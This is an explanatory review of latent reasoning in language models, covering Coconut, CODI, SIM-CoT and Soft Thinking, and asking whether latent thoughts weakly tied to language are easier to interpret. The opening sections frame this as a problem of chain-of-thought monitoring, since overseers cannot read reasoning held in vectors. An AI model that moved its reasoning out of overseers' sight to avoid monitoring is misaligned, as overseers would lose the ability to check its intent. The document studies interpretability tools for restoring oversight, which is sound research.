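# Whether latent representations trained away from natural language are easier to interpret

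## How a model can reason in vectors instead of words

In latent reasoning, a language model works through some or all of the steps between a question and its answer in vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. Most models that solve hard problems today write their reasoning steps out as text, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. A latent thought is a vector that the model produces as a reasoning step and feeds back into itself without turning it into a word. Training can tie latent thoughts closely to language, for instance by making them stand in for sentences that the model used to write, or it can tie them more loosely. A model's natural-language prior is how strongly its training and design push its internal vectors to line up with words and written reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether a weak prior makes latent thoughts easier or harder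 to interpret.

The disagreement matters because overseers can read written reasoning but not latent thoughts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that developers can check reasoning in human language for the intent to misbehave, although they will miss some misbehaviour. Part of the reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model has moved into vectors, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). If more reasoning does, overseers will need another way to find out what it contains.

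### From tokens to hidden states and back

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for small experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. As nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT*, the model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per token. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers in the largest version of GPT-2.

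The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this case. Each layer takes the current vector, draws on the vectors at earlier positions in the text through a mechanism called attention, and adds a correction:

h(next layer) = h + F(h)

The vector at any stage of this process is a hidden state. To get a word out, the model multiplies the last hidden state at position t, written h(t), by an output matrix W. The product is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

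p(next token) = softmax(W h(t))

In GPT-2, the output matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix, so the model uses the same values to turn tokens into vectors and to turn its final vectors into token scores. The program picks a token according to the model's output probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model on the longer text.

A forward pass is one run through a model's layers. Each pass allows a fixed number of computing steps, which is too few for many problems, but a model that writes out its reasoning can spread the work over several passes. Suppose a shop buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and sells 2 pens. A model that writes "3 × 4 = 12" then has the 12 in its input and can use another pass to compute 12 − 2 = 10. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on school maths problems. It answered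 42.9% correctly with written steps and 16.5% when it had to answer at once.

In symbols, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the probability of a written chain of steps s1 to sM, for a question x, as a product:

p(s1, …, sM | x) = p(s1 | x) × p(s2 | x, s1) × … × p(sM | x, s1, …, sM−1)

Every factor depends only on the question and on text that anyone can read. However, the text doesn't show the computation inside each pass, so written reasoning is never a full record. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring this reasoning can fail. The text may omit information an overseer needs, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text.

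### Feeding back the hidden state

Picking a token discards most of what the hidden state contained. A vector of 1,600 numbers shrinks to one choice among 50,257, which carries at most about 16 bits of information. The constant conversion also costs computing power, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains. The simplest latent reasoning models leave the conversion out. In ordinary generation, the next input vector e(t+1) is the embedding of the token that the program has just picked:

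e(t+1) = embedding of a token picked from softmax(W h(t))

In latent reasoning, the hidden state itself supplies the next input:

e(t+1) = g(h(t))

The function g processes the model's output before it returns as input. It can be a small trained network, or it can leave the output unchanged, as in Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, which feeds the last hidden state directly back in after the network's usual final rescaling.

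On the pens problem, such a model would read the question, and a special marker would then open the latent stretch. The hidden state at the marker becomes the next input vector, the layers turn it into a second hidden state, which is fed back in turn, and so on. After a set number of rounds, a closing marker ends the stretch and the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens, without having had to produce anything that looks like "12" along the way. Hao and colleagues also tried letting a trained classifier decide when to stop, but it worked about as well as a fixed length, so they kept to six latent thoughts for each maths problem.

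The usual training procedure adjusts each number in a network according to its effect on the final error, but it cannot pass smoothly through the choice of a token, because that choice is an abrupt step. With latent thoughts, the model skips this choice and the whole chain is continuous, so training can use errors in the answer to change even the earliest vector. Whether the vectors still resemble language depends on the rest of the training objective.

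At every step in Coconut, the input also includes the embeddings of the whole question, and the model can attend to them. It can therefore compute its answer directly from the question and bypass the latent thoughts, which researchers call a shortcut. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* abbreviates the latent chain to h(k) = f(h(k−1)), which leaves out the question and shows each thought depending only on the previous one.

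A looped model can also reason in vectors. It applies the same layers several times for each token, so the extra computation happens before it outputs a word.

Latent reasoning most obviously causes the second of the three failures in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The vector may fully encode the product 12, but no overseer can see that by looking at it. Interpretability researchers who study latent thoughts are trying to make them legible again.

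### Four tools

The **logit lens** applies the output matrix W to a hidden state h that the model would not have turned into a word. It first rescales h as the model normally does before output, then computes W h to rank the entire vocabulary. In the pens example, a researcher would check whether "12" ranks near the top for one of the latent thoughts. When nostalgebraist introduced the technique on GPT-2, the lens often produced a sensible guess at the next token from the middle layers, and later layers refined it. The lens needs no training and no list of facts to look for. But it can return only vocabulary items, and it works only where a hidden state uses roughly the same coordinates as the last layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, and yield nonsense under the lens.

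In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens's top-ranked token for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens applies a learned correction, A h + b, to the state h before decoding it, with a separate A and b for each layer. They fitted the corrections to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible, and predictions improved across the models they tested. A nonsensical reading from the plain logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a state has no readable content.

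**Probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from hidden states. To look for the product in problems like the one about pens, researchers would run the model on thousands of them, record a latent thought from each run, label it with the correct product, and test the classifier on new problems. Because the classifier learns its own mapping, probing still works if the vectors have been rotated. But someone has to choose the labels in advance, according to course notes by the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the internals of neural networks. A probe for products will not reveal a quantity that nobody thought to label. A probe can also predict the product correctly when the vector contains only the 3 and the 4, because a powerful enough classifier can learn to multiply them itself.

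**Patching** replaces a hidden state with one from another run. A researcher might run the model on 6 boxes of 4 pens, copy one of its latent thoughts into the run with 3 boxes, and let that run continue. If the thought contains the product and the model relies on it, the answer should change from 10 to 24 − 2 = 22. A change to exactly 22 is good evidence, but a change to some other number is much weaker evidence, since almost any disturbance can spoil an answer. Even the predicted change leaves some doubt about what the thought contains, because the copied vector could include anything that differs between the two runs. It might contain the number of boxes, which the model multiplies later. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

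Ablation removes a hidden state, or one direction within it, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how much performance drops. This can show that the model needs something there, but not what it needs. Large drops can be misleading, because later layers may fail only from receiving an input unlike anything they met in training. Hidden states also often have a few dimensions with extreme values, and Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing one of these drastically harmed performance.

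### Decodable information and used information

A logit lens or a probe can show that a fact can be decoded from a vector, but not that the model uses it. The model uses the fact only if later computation depends on it, so that changing the fact in the vector changes the output in the way the fact's meaning predicts. Patching and ablation can provide evidence of this dependence.

A model may not use the content that a readout decodes from its latent thoughts. For example, a latent thought may contain "12" as a by-product while the model reaches its answer by a shortcut from the prompt. The readout is then correct but does not show an overseer how the model reached its answer. Conversely, the model may depend entirely on a vector whose content no available readout recovers, as with the rotated copy of GPT-2.

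Belrose and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their tuned lens. They required that directions in the hidden state with a strong influence on the lens also strongly influence the model's output, and in the same way. For example, a change that doubles the lens's probability for "dog" should have a similar effect on the model's. When they ablated the directions that most influenced the lens, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately. This is reassuring for ordinary hidden states in ordinary language models, but less certain to hold for latent thoughts, which may never have been trained to predict a word.

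Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model uses its latent thoughts. Hao and colleagues trained a second model on the same schedule as Coconut but replaced every latent thought with the same filler token, so that no hidden state was fed back in. This model scored 100.0% and 96.6% on two sets of logic puzzles, compared with 99.8% and 97.0% for Coconut. On the maths problems it scored 24.1%, compared with 34.1% for Coconut. High puzzle scores are therefore not evidence that the feedback helped, though it probably did help on the maths problems. Because the two models were trained separately, only interventions on Coconut's own vectors can settle whether it relies on its latent thoughts.

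### The word "neuralese"

Many writers call the content of such vectors "neuralese". The term comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), which studied a different situation, where several networks had learned to cooperate in games by sending each other vectors. In one game, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The cars might have been exchanging exact coordinates or only signalling when they entered and left, and nobody could tell which from the vectors.

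Andreas and colleagues set out to translate the messages. They had no bilingual examples to learn from, so they compared messages by their effect on a listener. A vector and an English phrase mean the same, on their definition, if they lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation. For a vector z and a phrase z′, they measured the mismatch as

q(z, z′) = average of D(belief after z, belief after z′)

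where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average runs over the contexts in which the messages occur. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest q. They also proved that a listener who acts rationally on a translation with mismatch at most D loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

They rejected the alternative of choosing whatever phrase makes the listener act correctly, because such a phrase can still give the listener a false belief. In their example, one language has a word for each shape and the other distinguishes only "few" sides from "many", while the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but wrongly believe that the shape has few sides.

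"Neuralese" now usually refers to what a single model passes to itself. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) applies the term to designs in which a model feeds back a stream of numbers between passes instead of English text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand or monitor. The 2017 definition required only that the messages bear little outward resemblance to language, and the researchers who proposed it went on to translate them. Hashim's description makes unreadability part of the definition, so it assumes what experiments on latent thoughts are meant to test.

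## What the competing claims say

Much of the dispute concerns one small model, CODI. Like Coconut, it produces six latent thoughts before answering. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a single network simultaneously both to write out its reasoning before the answer and to answer after latent thoughts alone. A further training term pushes the hidden states just before the answer to match across the two tasks. The training does not specify what any particular latent thought should contain.

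### Weakly tied models as test objects

In December 2025, six interpretability researchers called CODI a reasonable model to study because its latent thoughts have a relatively weak natural-language prior. They gave this reason in a single sentence, so the argument here is a reconstruction. If training forces every latent thought to encode a written step, recovering that step only confirms that the training worked, and tells researchers little about models whose latent thoughts were not trained towards natural language.

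Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, describe a method with exactly this kind of built-in success. During training, they add a second network, a decoder, which receives one latent thought z(k) and has to write the matching step s(k) of the gold trace, the known correct sequence of steps. Training minimises

L(step) = −[log p(s1 | z1) + … + log p(sK | zK)]

so each thought comes to contain whatever the decoder needs. On the pens problem, the decoder would learn to write "3 × 4 = 12" from the first thought. Wei and colleagues drop the decoder when the model is in ordinary use, but they also offer it as a way to interpret the thoughts. It may work well for that, but its success is no guide to models without the same training.

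In terms of probability, a success S supports the claim G that a tool works generally only if S would be less likely were G false. The strength of the support is the ratio

P(S | G) / P(S | not G)

Both probabilities are close to 1 for SIM-CoT's thoughts and its own decoder, so their ratio is also close to 1. When thoughts are weakly tied, the denominator is smaller, so the same success gives a higher ratio.

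The argument that CODI is the better test object does not imply that its latent thoughts are easier to read than SIM-CoT's. It also assumes that future models' latent thoughts will be only weakly tied to natural language. If developers instead supervise latent thoughts step by step, SIM-CoT will be the better test object. The six researchers who found that swapping CODI's latent thoughts sometimes changed its answers as predicted were cautious about generalizing their results. They pointed out that CODI learns to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which may lead it to reason similarly in both. They thought that models trained purely by reward might develop more alien representations.

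### Readable words that the model may not use

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) warn of "false interpretability", where a latent thought contains information that looks like an explanation but does not affect what the model does. They used matched controls, which share a model's training except for the one feature under test, and found the same readable patterns in controls that lacked the supposed reasoning mechanism. They argue that researchers should therefore treat latent thoughts as hidden computation and test whether a thought affects behaviour before interpreting its content.

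A strong natural-language prior could make false readings more common. Training that pushes latent thoughts towards words helps the logit lens return sensible words, whether or not later layers use them. If a thought in the pens problem decodes to "12", an overseer has little reason to look further, whereas nonsense wouldn't suggest a false explanation. Aswal and colleagues warn about readable content in any latent reasoning model, but they don't claim that a stronger prior makes the problem worse.

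*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that step. It compared four training methods and found that stronger supervision of the latent thoughts made shortcuts less common. If a strongly supervised model does run its calculation through its latent thoughts, it is more likely to use the content that can be read from them. Aswal and colleagues reply to this argument that forcing a model to depend on its latent thoughts does not by itself show that they implement faithful reasoning. The model might depend on something else in the same vector.

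The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that latent thoughts are useful only when they carry information that would be lost in converting them to a token, so a readout into words misses exactly what latent reasoning added. Token embeddings are also sparse in the space of possible vectors, so many latent thoughts may have no short, faithful translation. The claim about usefulness is too strong, because a thought that carried only "12" would still save the model from writing several tokens. But a readout doesn't show how much of the vector it leaves out. Cui and colleagues found that strong supervision limits how many candidate steps a thought can hold, which might leave less for a readout to miss.

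Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, they conclude that latent thoughts are compressed, faithful encodings of real reasoning steps rather than artifacts of training. Part of their evidence is that a linear map brings latent thoughts much closer to the hidden states of a model that writes the same steps out. By Aswal and colleagues' standard, that resemblance can't establish faithfulness, because a by-product could resemble those states too. Chang and colleagues also changed some answers by editing the thoughts, which is better evidence that the thoughts matter. However, their most effective edit moved a vector in whatever direction made the correct answer more likely, so it didn't test whether the decoded content was responsible for the change.

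### Tools that may depend on the tie

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) decoded plausible reasoning traces for many of the maths problems that Coconut and CODI answered correctly. They cautioned that this success "may be an artifact" of training both models on gold traces. They wrote that the logit lens might fail on models with a weaker natural-language prior, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

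Coconut's training gradually replaces written steps with latent thoughts in a model that has already learned to write those steps. This probably helps keep the thoughts in coordinates that the lens can decode. Without such training, a model's latent thoughts could resemble the hidden states of the rotated copy of GPT-2, which the lens decodes as nonsense even though the model can use them.

One of Shen and colleagues' experiments fits this tool-dependence argument. They trained a variant of CODI against a separate, fixed teacher, so the model never learned to write out its reasoning, and decoding its latent thoughts produced nothing meaningful. But accuracy on school maths also fell from 43.7% to 27.1%. The variant may not have learned to reason in steps, in which case there was little to decode. Testing the argument properly would require a model that is weakly tied to natural language but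 reasons as well as a strongly tied one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied no such model, so their warning is a hypothesis that their results can't confirm.

### Whole thoughts in few vectors

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that latent thoughts could be easier to interpret because one vector can replace a whole sentence. Its author expects written reasoning to become unreadable anyway as developers optimise models more heavily. A model uses the same weights for its reasoning and its output, so training on the output can also change how it reasons in text. Overseers would then have to decipher long passages of strange text in which every token influences later ones. The author thinks that good tools could extract an idea more easily from a single vector. Latent thoughts also look quite unlike output text already, which may protect them from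 the side effects of training on the output.

The author thinks the main point is about 80% likely to be false and that polysemantic vectors are its weakest part. These vectors encode several ideas at once, so fewer vectors don't necessarily mean less to read. For example, the GPT-2 version of CODI replaces about 25 written tokens with six thoughts of 768 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, the thoughts can hold 6 × 768 × 16 = 73,728 bits, while 25 tokens carry at most about 400. The model probably uses only a small part of that capacity, but the number of vectors doesn't show how much.

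Researchers also cannot read each vector in isolation, because a latent thought can draw on the question and all earlier thoughts, just as a written token can. In CODI, Shen and colleagues noticed seemingly meaningless thoughts between those that decoded to intermediate results. They suspected that one calculation can take more than one pass, which would spread a single idea over several vectors.

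Readers of the LessWrong post raised two further objections. One doubted that the model compresses a thought at all, since latent reasoning is meant to avoid compressing the internal state into a token. The other pointed out that nearly all of an ordinary model's reasoning already happens between layers and never reaches the text. This reader argued that written tokens at least force the computation through understandable checkpoints, and that without them it can stay arbitrarily tangled.

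*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* makes a similar compression argument, although its author still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety. The argument depends on tools such as verbalizers working well. A verbalizer is a language model that learns to describe another model's hidden states in text. The author trained one on the latent thoughts of a CODI model, and its descriptions were mostly coherent but wrong.

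### Two descriptions of the same model

The six researchers chose CODI for its weak natural-language prior, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat the same model's prior as comparatively strong. Both descriptions are fair, because CODI is tied to language more loosely than SIM-CoT but more tightly than a model that never trained on written reasoning steps. Shen and colleagues wrote that CODI's thoughts "lack explicit imitation targets", but also that the training injects supervision from written reasoning. Cui and colleagues class CODI as weakly supervised, whereas *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a short research project, uses the looped model Huginn partly because Huginn, unlike CODI, has no prior from written reasoning.

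The test-object argument is compatible with the worry about misreading. If readable words can be by-products, success on language-like vectors is even less informative, which strengthens the case for studying models whose vectors are only weakly tied to language. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's warning is in tension with both. Loosening that tie might remove the correct readings along with the false ones, leaving researchers with a better test object but no tool that works on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe could be right about the tools and weakly tied models could still be the best place to test them, because a failure there would also be informative. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether to expect present tools to succeed.

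### What "easier to interpret" can mean

Latent thoughts may be easier to interpret because researchers need less computing, labelling and tool-building to decode them. The tool-dependence and compression arguments are both about this effort, but they have opposite conclusions.

Alternatively, latent thoughts may be less prone to misreading. One way to make this precise is

misreading rate = (decoded items that the model does not use) / (all decoded items)

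The rate is a better measure than the number of errors, because a lens that never returns anything readable makes no errors but is no help.

Finally, some latent thoughts may be more informative, in that a method that works on them is more likely to work on future models. Only this sense matters for the test-object argument. SIM-CoT's thoughts take little effort to decode, but by that argument they are a poor guide to weakly tied models. A network trained by reward alone could take a lot of effort to decode and be far more informative.

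### How to measure the prior

"Natural-language prior" is just as ambiguous, because researchers can measure it in at least three ways that may disagree.

**Closeness to word embeddings.** Wei and colleagues took the average distance between the latent thoughts and the centre of the vocabulary:

d = average over k of ‖z(k) − ē‖

where ē is the mean of all token embeddings. When training collapsed in their experiments, this distance grew and the decoded thoughts lost operators such as + and −. But the centre of the vocabulary is not itself a word, and a vector can lie near it while being far from every token. Chang and colleagues discuss a more direct quantity, the squared distance between a hidden state and the embedding of its top-scoring token.

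**Supervision by written steps** is a property of the training, so researchers can determine it without examining the latent vectors. Cui and colleagues classify supervision as weak if training shapes the latent thoughts only indirectly, through later text, the final answer or the last hidden states, and as strong if training aligns the thoughts with individual steps or tokens. Coconut and CODI are weakly supervised by this definition, and SIM-CoT is strongly supervised. The classification leaves out other connections to language, most importantly pretraining on text, which all of these models share.

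**Legibility of the readout** is the share of known steps that a tool recovers. When Chang and colleagues applied the output matrix to latent thoughts, the top token was correct 38% of the time. Among problems that CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found matching intermediate results 97.1% of the time for one-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. Using legibility to measure the prior is circular, because it makes the claim "a strong prior produces readable thoughts" true by definition.

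CODI's prior is therefore weak when measured by supervision but fairly strong when measured by legibility, at least on short maths problems. Supervision is the most useful measure for testing the competing claims, because researchers can vary it and then see what happens to legibility.

### Predictions

None of the four arguments includes a full list of predictions, so the entries below extend each argument to the main kinds of study.

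| Kind of study | Test-object argument | Misreading argument | Tool-dependence argument | Compression argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary readouts | Success on weakly tied thoughts is stronger evidence for a tool | Readable steps appear even where the model does not use them | Fewer steps are recoverable as the tie loosens | One thought decodes to a whole step |
| Interventions | Some swaps in weakly tied models change the answer as predicted | Changing the decoded content often leaves the answer unchanged | Patching shows dependence, but the content is hard to name | Editing one vector changes one complete idea |
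| Controlled comparisons | Tools that work on weakly tied models also work on strongly tied ones, but not always the reverse | Controls without the supposed mechanism show the same readable patterns | At equal accuracy, less training on written steps makes thoughts less legible | At equal accuracy, a few latent thoughts take less work to explain than long written reasoning |
| Looped models | Success counts for more, because there is no training on written steps | False but convincing readings are rarer | The plain logit lens fails or needs adapting | No clear prediction |
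| Networks trained on games or by reward | These are the most demanding and informative tests | Few readings in words, so few false ones | Vocabulary readouts fail; probes work only for facts chosen in advance | Useful only if each vector holds few ideas |
| Verbalizers | Accurate descriptions of weakly tied thoughts are strong evidence for the tool | Some fluent descriptions conflict with the results of interventions | Accuracy falls on states unlike those of ordinary text | A good verbalizer can describe a whole thought from one vector |

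## How training ties latent thoughts to language or loosens the tie

Training can tie latent thoughts to language by restricting where the vectors lie, for example by building each one from word embeddings. It can also let the vectors lie anywhere but require that a decoder can recover written steps from them, or only that they help the model predict later text. Some methods restrict the position of the vectors more than their content, and others do the opposite, so any ranking of methods by how closely they tie latent thoughts to language is approximate.

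### Mixtures of word embeddings

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, leave a model's weights unchanged and alter only the input it receives while it reasons. Instead of picking one token, Soft Thinking averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their output probabilities:

e(t+1) = p(1) E(1) + p(2) E(2) + … + p(V) E(V)

Here p(k) is the probability of token k, E(k) is its embedding and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "7" a probability of 0.1, the next input is 0.9 times the embedding of "12" plus 0.1 times the embedding of "7". There is no training and so no loss, and only this formula constrains the latent thought. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the vector lies in the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. According to *SofT-GRPO*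 (2025), this is why models can process such mixtures without further training.

Zhang and colleagues hoped that a mixture would let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. The exact probability of a final answer is 0.9 times its probability after "12" plus 0.1 times its probability after "7". Soft Thinking approximates this sum by running the model once on the mixture. The approximation would be exact only if the model's output depended linearly on its input. On four maths and science benchmarks, the method raised the average accuracy of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B from 83.8% to 86.3% and shortened its reasoning by 11.6%.

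Later work casts doubt on the idea of parallel reasoning. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models rely mostly on the most probable token in the mixture. At every fiftieth step, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) replaced the mixture with the embedding of its top token and compared the resulting hidden states with those the mixture produced. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.996, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The mixing weights had an average entropy of at most 0.18 nats, about as spread out as 1.2 equally likely tokens. Where the weights were more spread out, the alternatives were mostly prepositions or punctuation marks. Soft Thinking's latent thoughts are easy to read mainly because they contain little more than a token the model could have written.

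Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, train a model to produce mixtures that each stand for several written tokens. They cut the gold trace into segments of equal length and insert a placeholder after each one. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, computes a hidden state h(i) at each placeholder and converts it into a mixture:

a(i) = softmax(W h(i))

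z(i) = a(i, 1) E(1) + … + a(i, V) E(V)

In this first phase, the model has to write the rest of the trace and the answer from the question and the mixtures, while a mask hides the earlier written segments. Each mixture therefore has to carry forward what the later steps need. In the second phase, the encoder's weights a(i) become targets for the model's own output distribution q(i):

L = average of D(a(i), q(i)) + average of −log q(correct answer token)

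where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Random noise in the targets discourages the model from memorising them.

Deng and colleagues' formal definition of a latent thought allows any linear combination of embeddings, which hardly restricts anything because a large vocabulary can span the entire space. The softmax sets the real limit by keeping the weights positive and making them add up to 1. This limit also improved accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 52.4% on school maths with these weighted mixtures of embeddings, but 41.1% when the same procedure used raw hidden states.

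An overseer can read the weights a(i) directly, which isn't possible in most latent reasoning models. However, later layers receive only the vector z(i). Because there are far more tokens than dimensions, many different sets of weights produce the same vector, so the weights the overseer reads are one of many valid descriptions of the thought.

Other methods combine mixtures with hidden states. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) computes each latent thought from both the last hidden state and the vocabulary distribution. Wei and colleagues tried a weighted sum of a SIM-CoT thought and its Soft Thinking mixture, and accuracy on school maths rose only from 44.8% to 45.0%.

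### Targets taken from written steps

SIM-CoT lets latent thoughts lie anywhere, but its decoder must be able to write the matching step of the gold trace from each one. The full loss adds this requirement to the usual one for the answer:

L = λ(step) L(step) + λ(answer) L(answer)

The two λ values set the relative weight of each term. Training passes errors in the decoder's text back through the decoder to the latent thought, and from there to the model. The decoder receives one latent thought and no part of the question, so that vector has to supply the information the decoder needs to write "3 × 4 = 12". The vector need not contain the 12, because the decoder is itself a language model and might work out the product from the 3, the multiplication sign and the 4.

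The choice of decoder also affects accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.2 1B, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, while decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. They suggest that the same-size decoder worked better because it came from the same model and represented text in a compatible way. If so, the loss trains latent thoughts to match the decoder's way of representing text as well as the content of the written steps.

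Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, give each latent thought a target vector. Their method, CoLaR, takes c consecutive tokens of the gold trace and combines their embeddings:

target = (E(1) + … + E(c)) / √c

Each target is a sum of c embeddings divided by √c, which makes it √c times their average, although Cui and colleagues describe the targets as averages. Tan and colleagues avoid dividing by c because it shrinks the vectors. If the embeddings are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance σ², their average has variance σ²/c, while the scaled sum keeps variance σ². Because the target is larger than the average, it can fall outside the convex hull that confines Soft Thinking.

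A small added network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next target, and the program samples the next latent thought from that distribution. For each latent thought, the loss is

L = −log p(target) − log p(one token from the group)

The second term trains the model's ordinary output to predict a randomly chosen token from the group, which spreads the probability over all the group's tokens. Training also varies c at random, so the same model can later reason in longer or shorter chains.

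Adding token embeddings together discards their order, so "12 − 2" and "2 − 12" would have the same target if each formed a single group, even though their results differ. CoLaR therefore ties a latent thought more closely to the words of a step than to its meaning.

Tan and colleagues then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the latent thoughts that led to it. They also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so this stage could loosen the tie to language that the earlier training created.

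### Coconut's disappearing steps

Coconut gives its latent thoughts no target of their own. Training begins with ordinary written reasoning. At stage k, the first k written steps disappear and latent thoughts take their place, with a fixed number of thoughts for each step. The loss covers only the text that remains:

L(k) = −log p(steps k+1 to M, answer | question, latent thoughts)

In the pens problem, the model at first writes "3 × 4 = 12", "12 − 2 = 10" and the answer. At stage 1, two latent thoughts replace the first step, but the model still has to write the second. Storing 12 in the latent thoughts would help it begin that step correctly, although it could also recompute 12 from the question. At stage 2, four latent thoughts, two per step, replace both steps, and the model only has to write the answer. The loss no longer rewards keeping the 12 in a form that resembles the written number.

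Hao and colleagues stress that the loss trains latent thoughts only to help the model predict what follows, not to compress the deleted steps. They see this as an advantage because the model may find better representations of a step than human language offers. The tie to language comes largely from the order of training. When the first latent thoughts appear, the model's layers have already been trained to receive intermediate results as tokens, and small changes to those layers are probably easier to learn than an entirely new code.

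### CODI's loss on one problem

CODI has no stages. A single network performs a teacher task and a student task throughout training, with the loss

L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

One problem in its training data concerns a company with 600 employees, of whom 30% got promoted and 10% received a bonus. The question is how many got neither. The gold trace has four steps. The first finds that 180 employees got promoted, and the second that 60 received a bonus. The third adds these two numbers to get 240, and the last subtracts 240 from 600, which leaves 360.

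Shen and colleagues delete the last step of each reasoning trace before training. If that step remained, the network could copy the answer, such as 360, from the trace, and its hidden state before the answer would reflect little of the reasoning. Keeping the last step reduced the accuracy of their GPT-2 model from 43.7% to 31.7%.

In the teacher task, the network receives the question and learns to write the first three steps, the phrase "The answer is:" and the number 360. L(teacher) is the average of −log p over the tokens it has to write, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct token. At each position the network sees the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else.

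In the student task, the model receives the same question, followed by a marker that opens the latent stretch. It produces six latent thoughts, and a small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it is fed back as input. After a closing marker and the answer phrase, the model has to predict 360. If it gives that number a probability of 0.25, the loss L(student) is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 0.9 would reduce the loss to about 0.11.

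**The matching term.** L(match) compares the two tasks at the colon in "The answer is:", immediately before the answer. For M layers, it is

L(match) = (1/M) × sum over layers of |h(teacher) − h(student)|

where the vertical bars mean the total absolute difference between the two vectors. If the teacher's state in some layer began 2, −1, 0 and the student's began 1, −1, 2, these three numbers would contribute 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Shen and colleagues first divide by the standard deviation of the teacher's states, so that layers with large values do not dominate. Training also treats the teacher's states as fixed in this term, which means that the student's states move towards the teacher's and not the reverse. All three weights are 1 for GPT-2, but γ is 20 for Llama 3.2 1B, where the matching term is much smaller.

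In the teacher task, the network can read 240 from the written steps when it computes its state at the colon. In the student task, the matching term trains it to reach a similar state without those steps. It can do this by computing 180, 60 and 240 in the latent thoughts, or partly by computing from the question, which remains visible.

### Why CODI's place in the order is disputed

CODI's training targets tie latent thoughts to language more loosely than Coconut's do. In the early stages of Coconut's training, latent thoughts come before written steps and have to help predict them, whereas in CODI only the answer follows the latent thoughts. However, CODI trains the same network on written reasoning until training ends, while Coconut's last stage contains no written steps. Latent thoughts produced by the same weights as written reasoning may come to resemble it, even if they are not trained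 to predict it.

Published descriptions of CODI also differ. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as aligning hidden states "at specific reasoning steps", which would tie latent thoughts to language much more tightly than Shen and colleagues' loss, which aligns only a single position. Deng and colleagues group CODI with Coconut among methods that don't constrain latent thoughts by the vocabulary.

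Shen and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 help to separate the sources of the tie:

| Training | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|
| Full CODI | 43.7% |
| Separate teacher, trained alongside; student also learns to write steps | 42.7% |
| Separate, fixed teacher; student also learns to write steps | 42.2% |
| Separate, fixed teacher; student learns only latent reasoning | 27.1% |
| One network for both tasks, no matching term | 24.5% |
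| Answers only, no reasoning | 19.1% |

Sharing a network with the teacher adds only about one percentage point. Training the student to write out its reasoning steps adds far more, raising the student with a fixed teacher from 27.1% to 42.2%. But this training does little without the matching term. The network trained without that term still wrote out its reasoning well, but the skill did not carry over to its latent thoughts.

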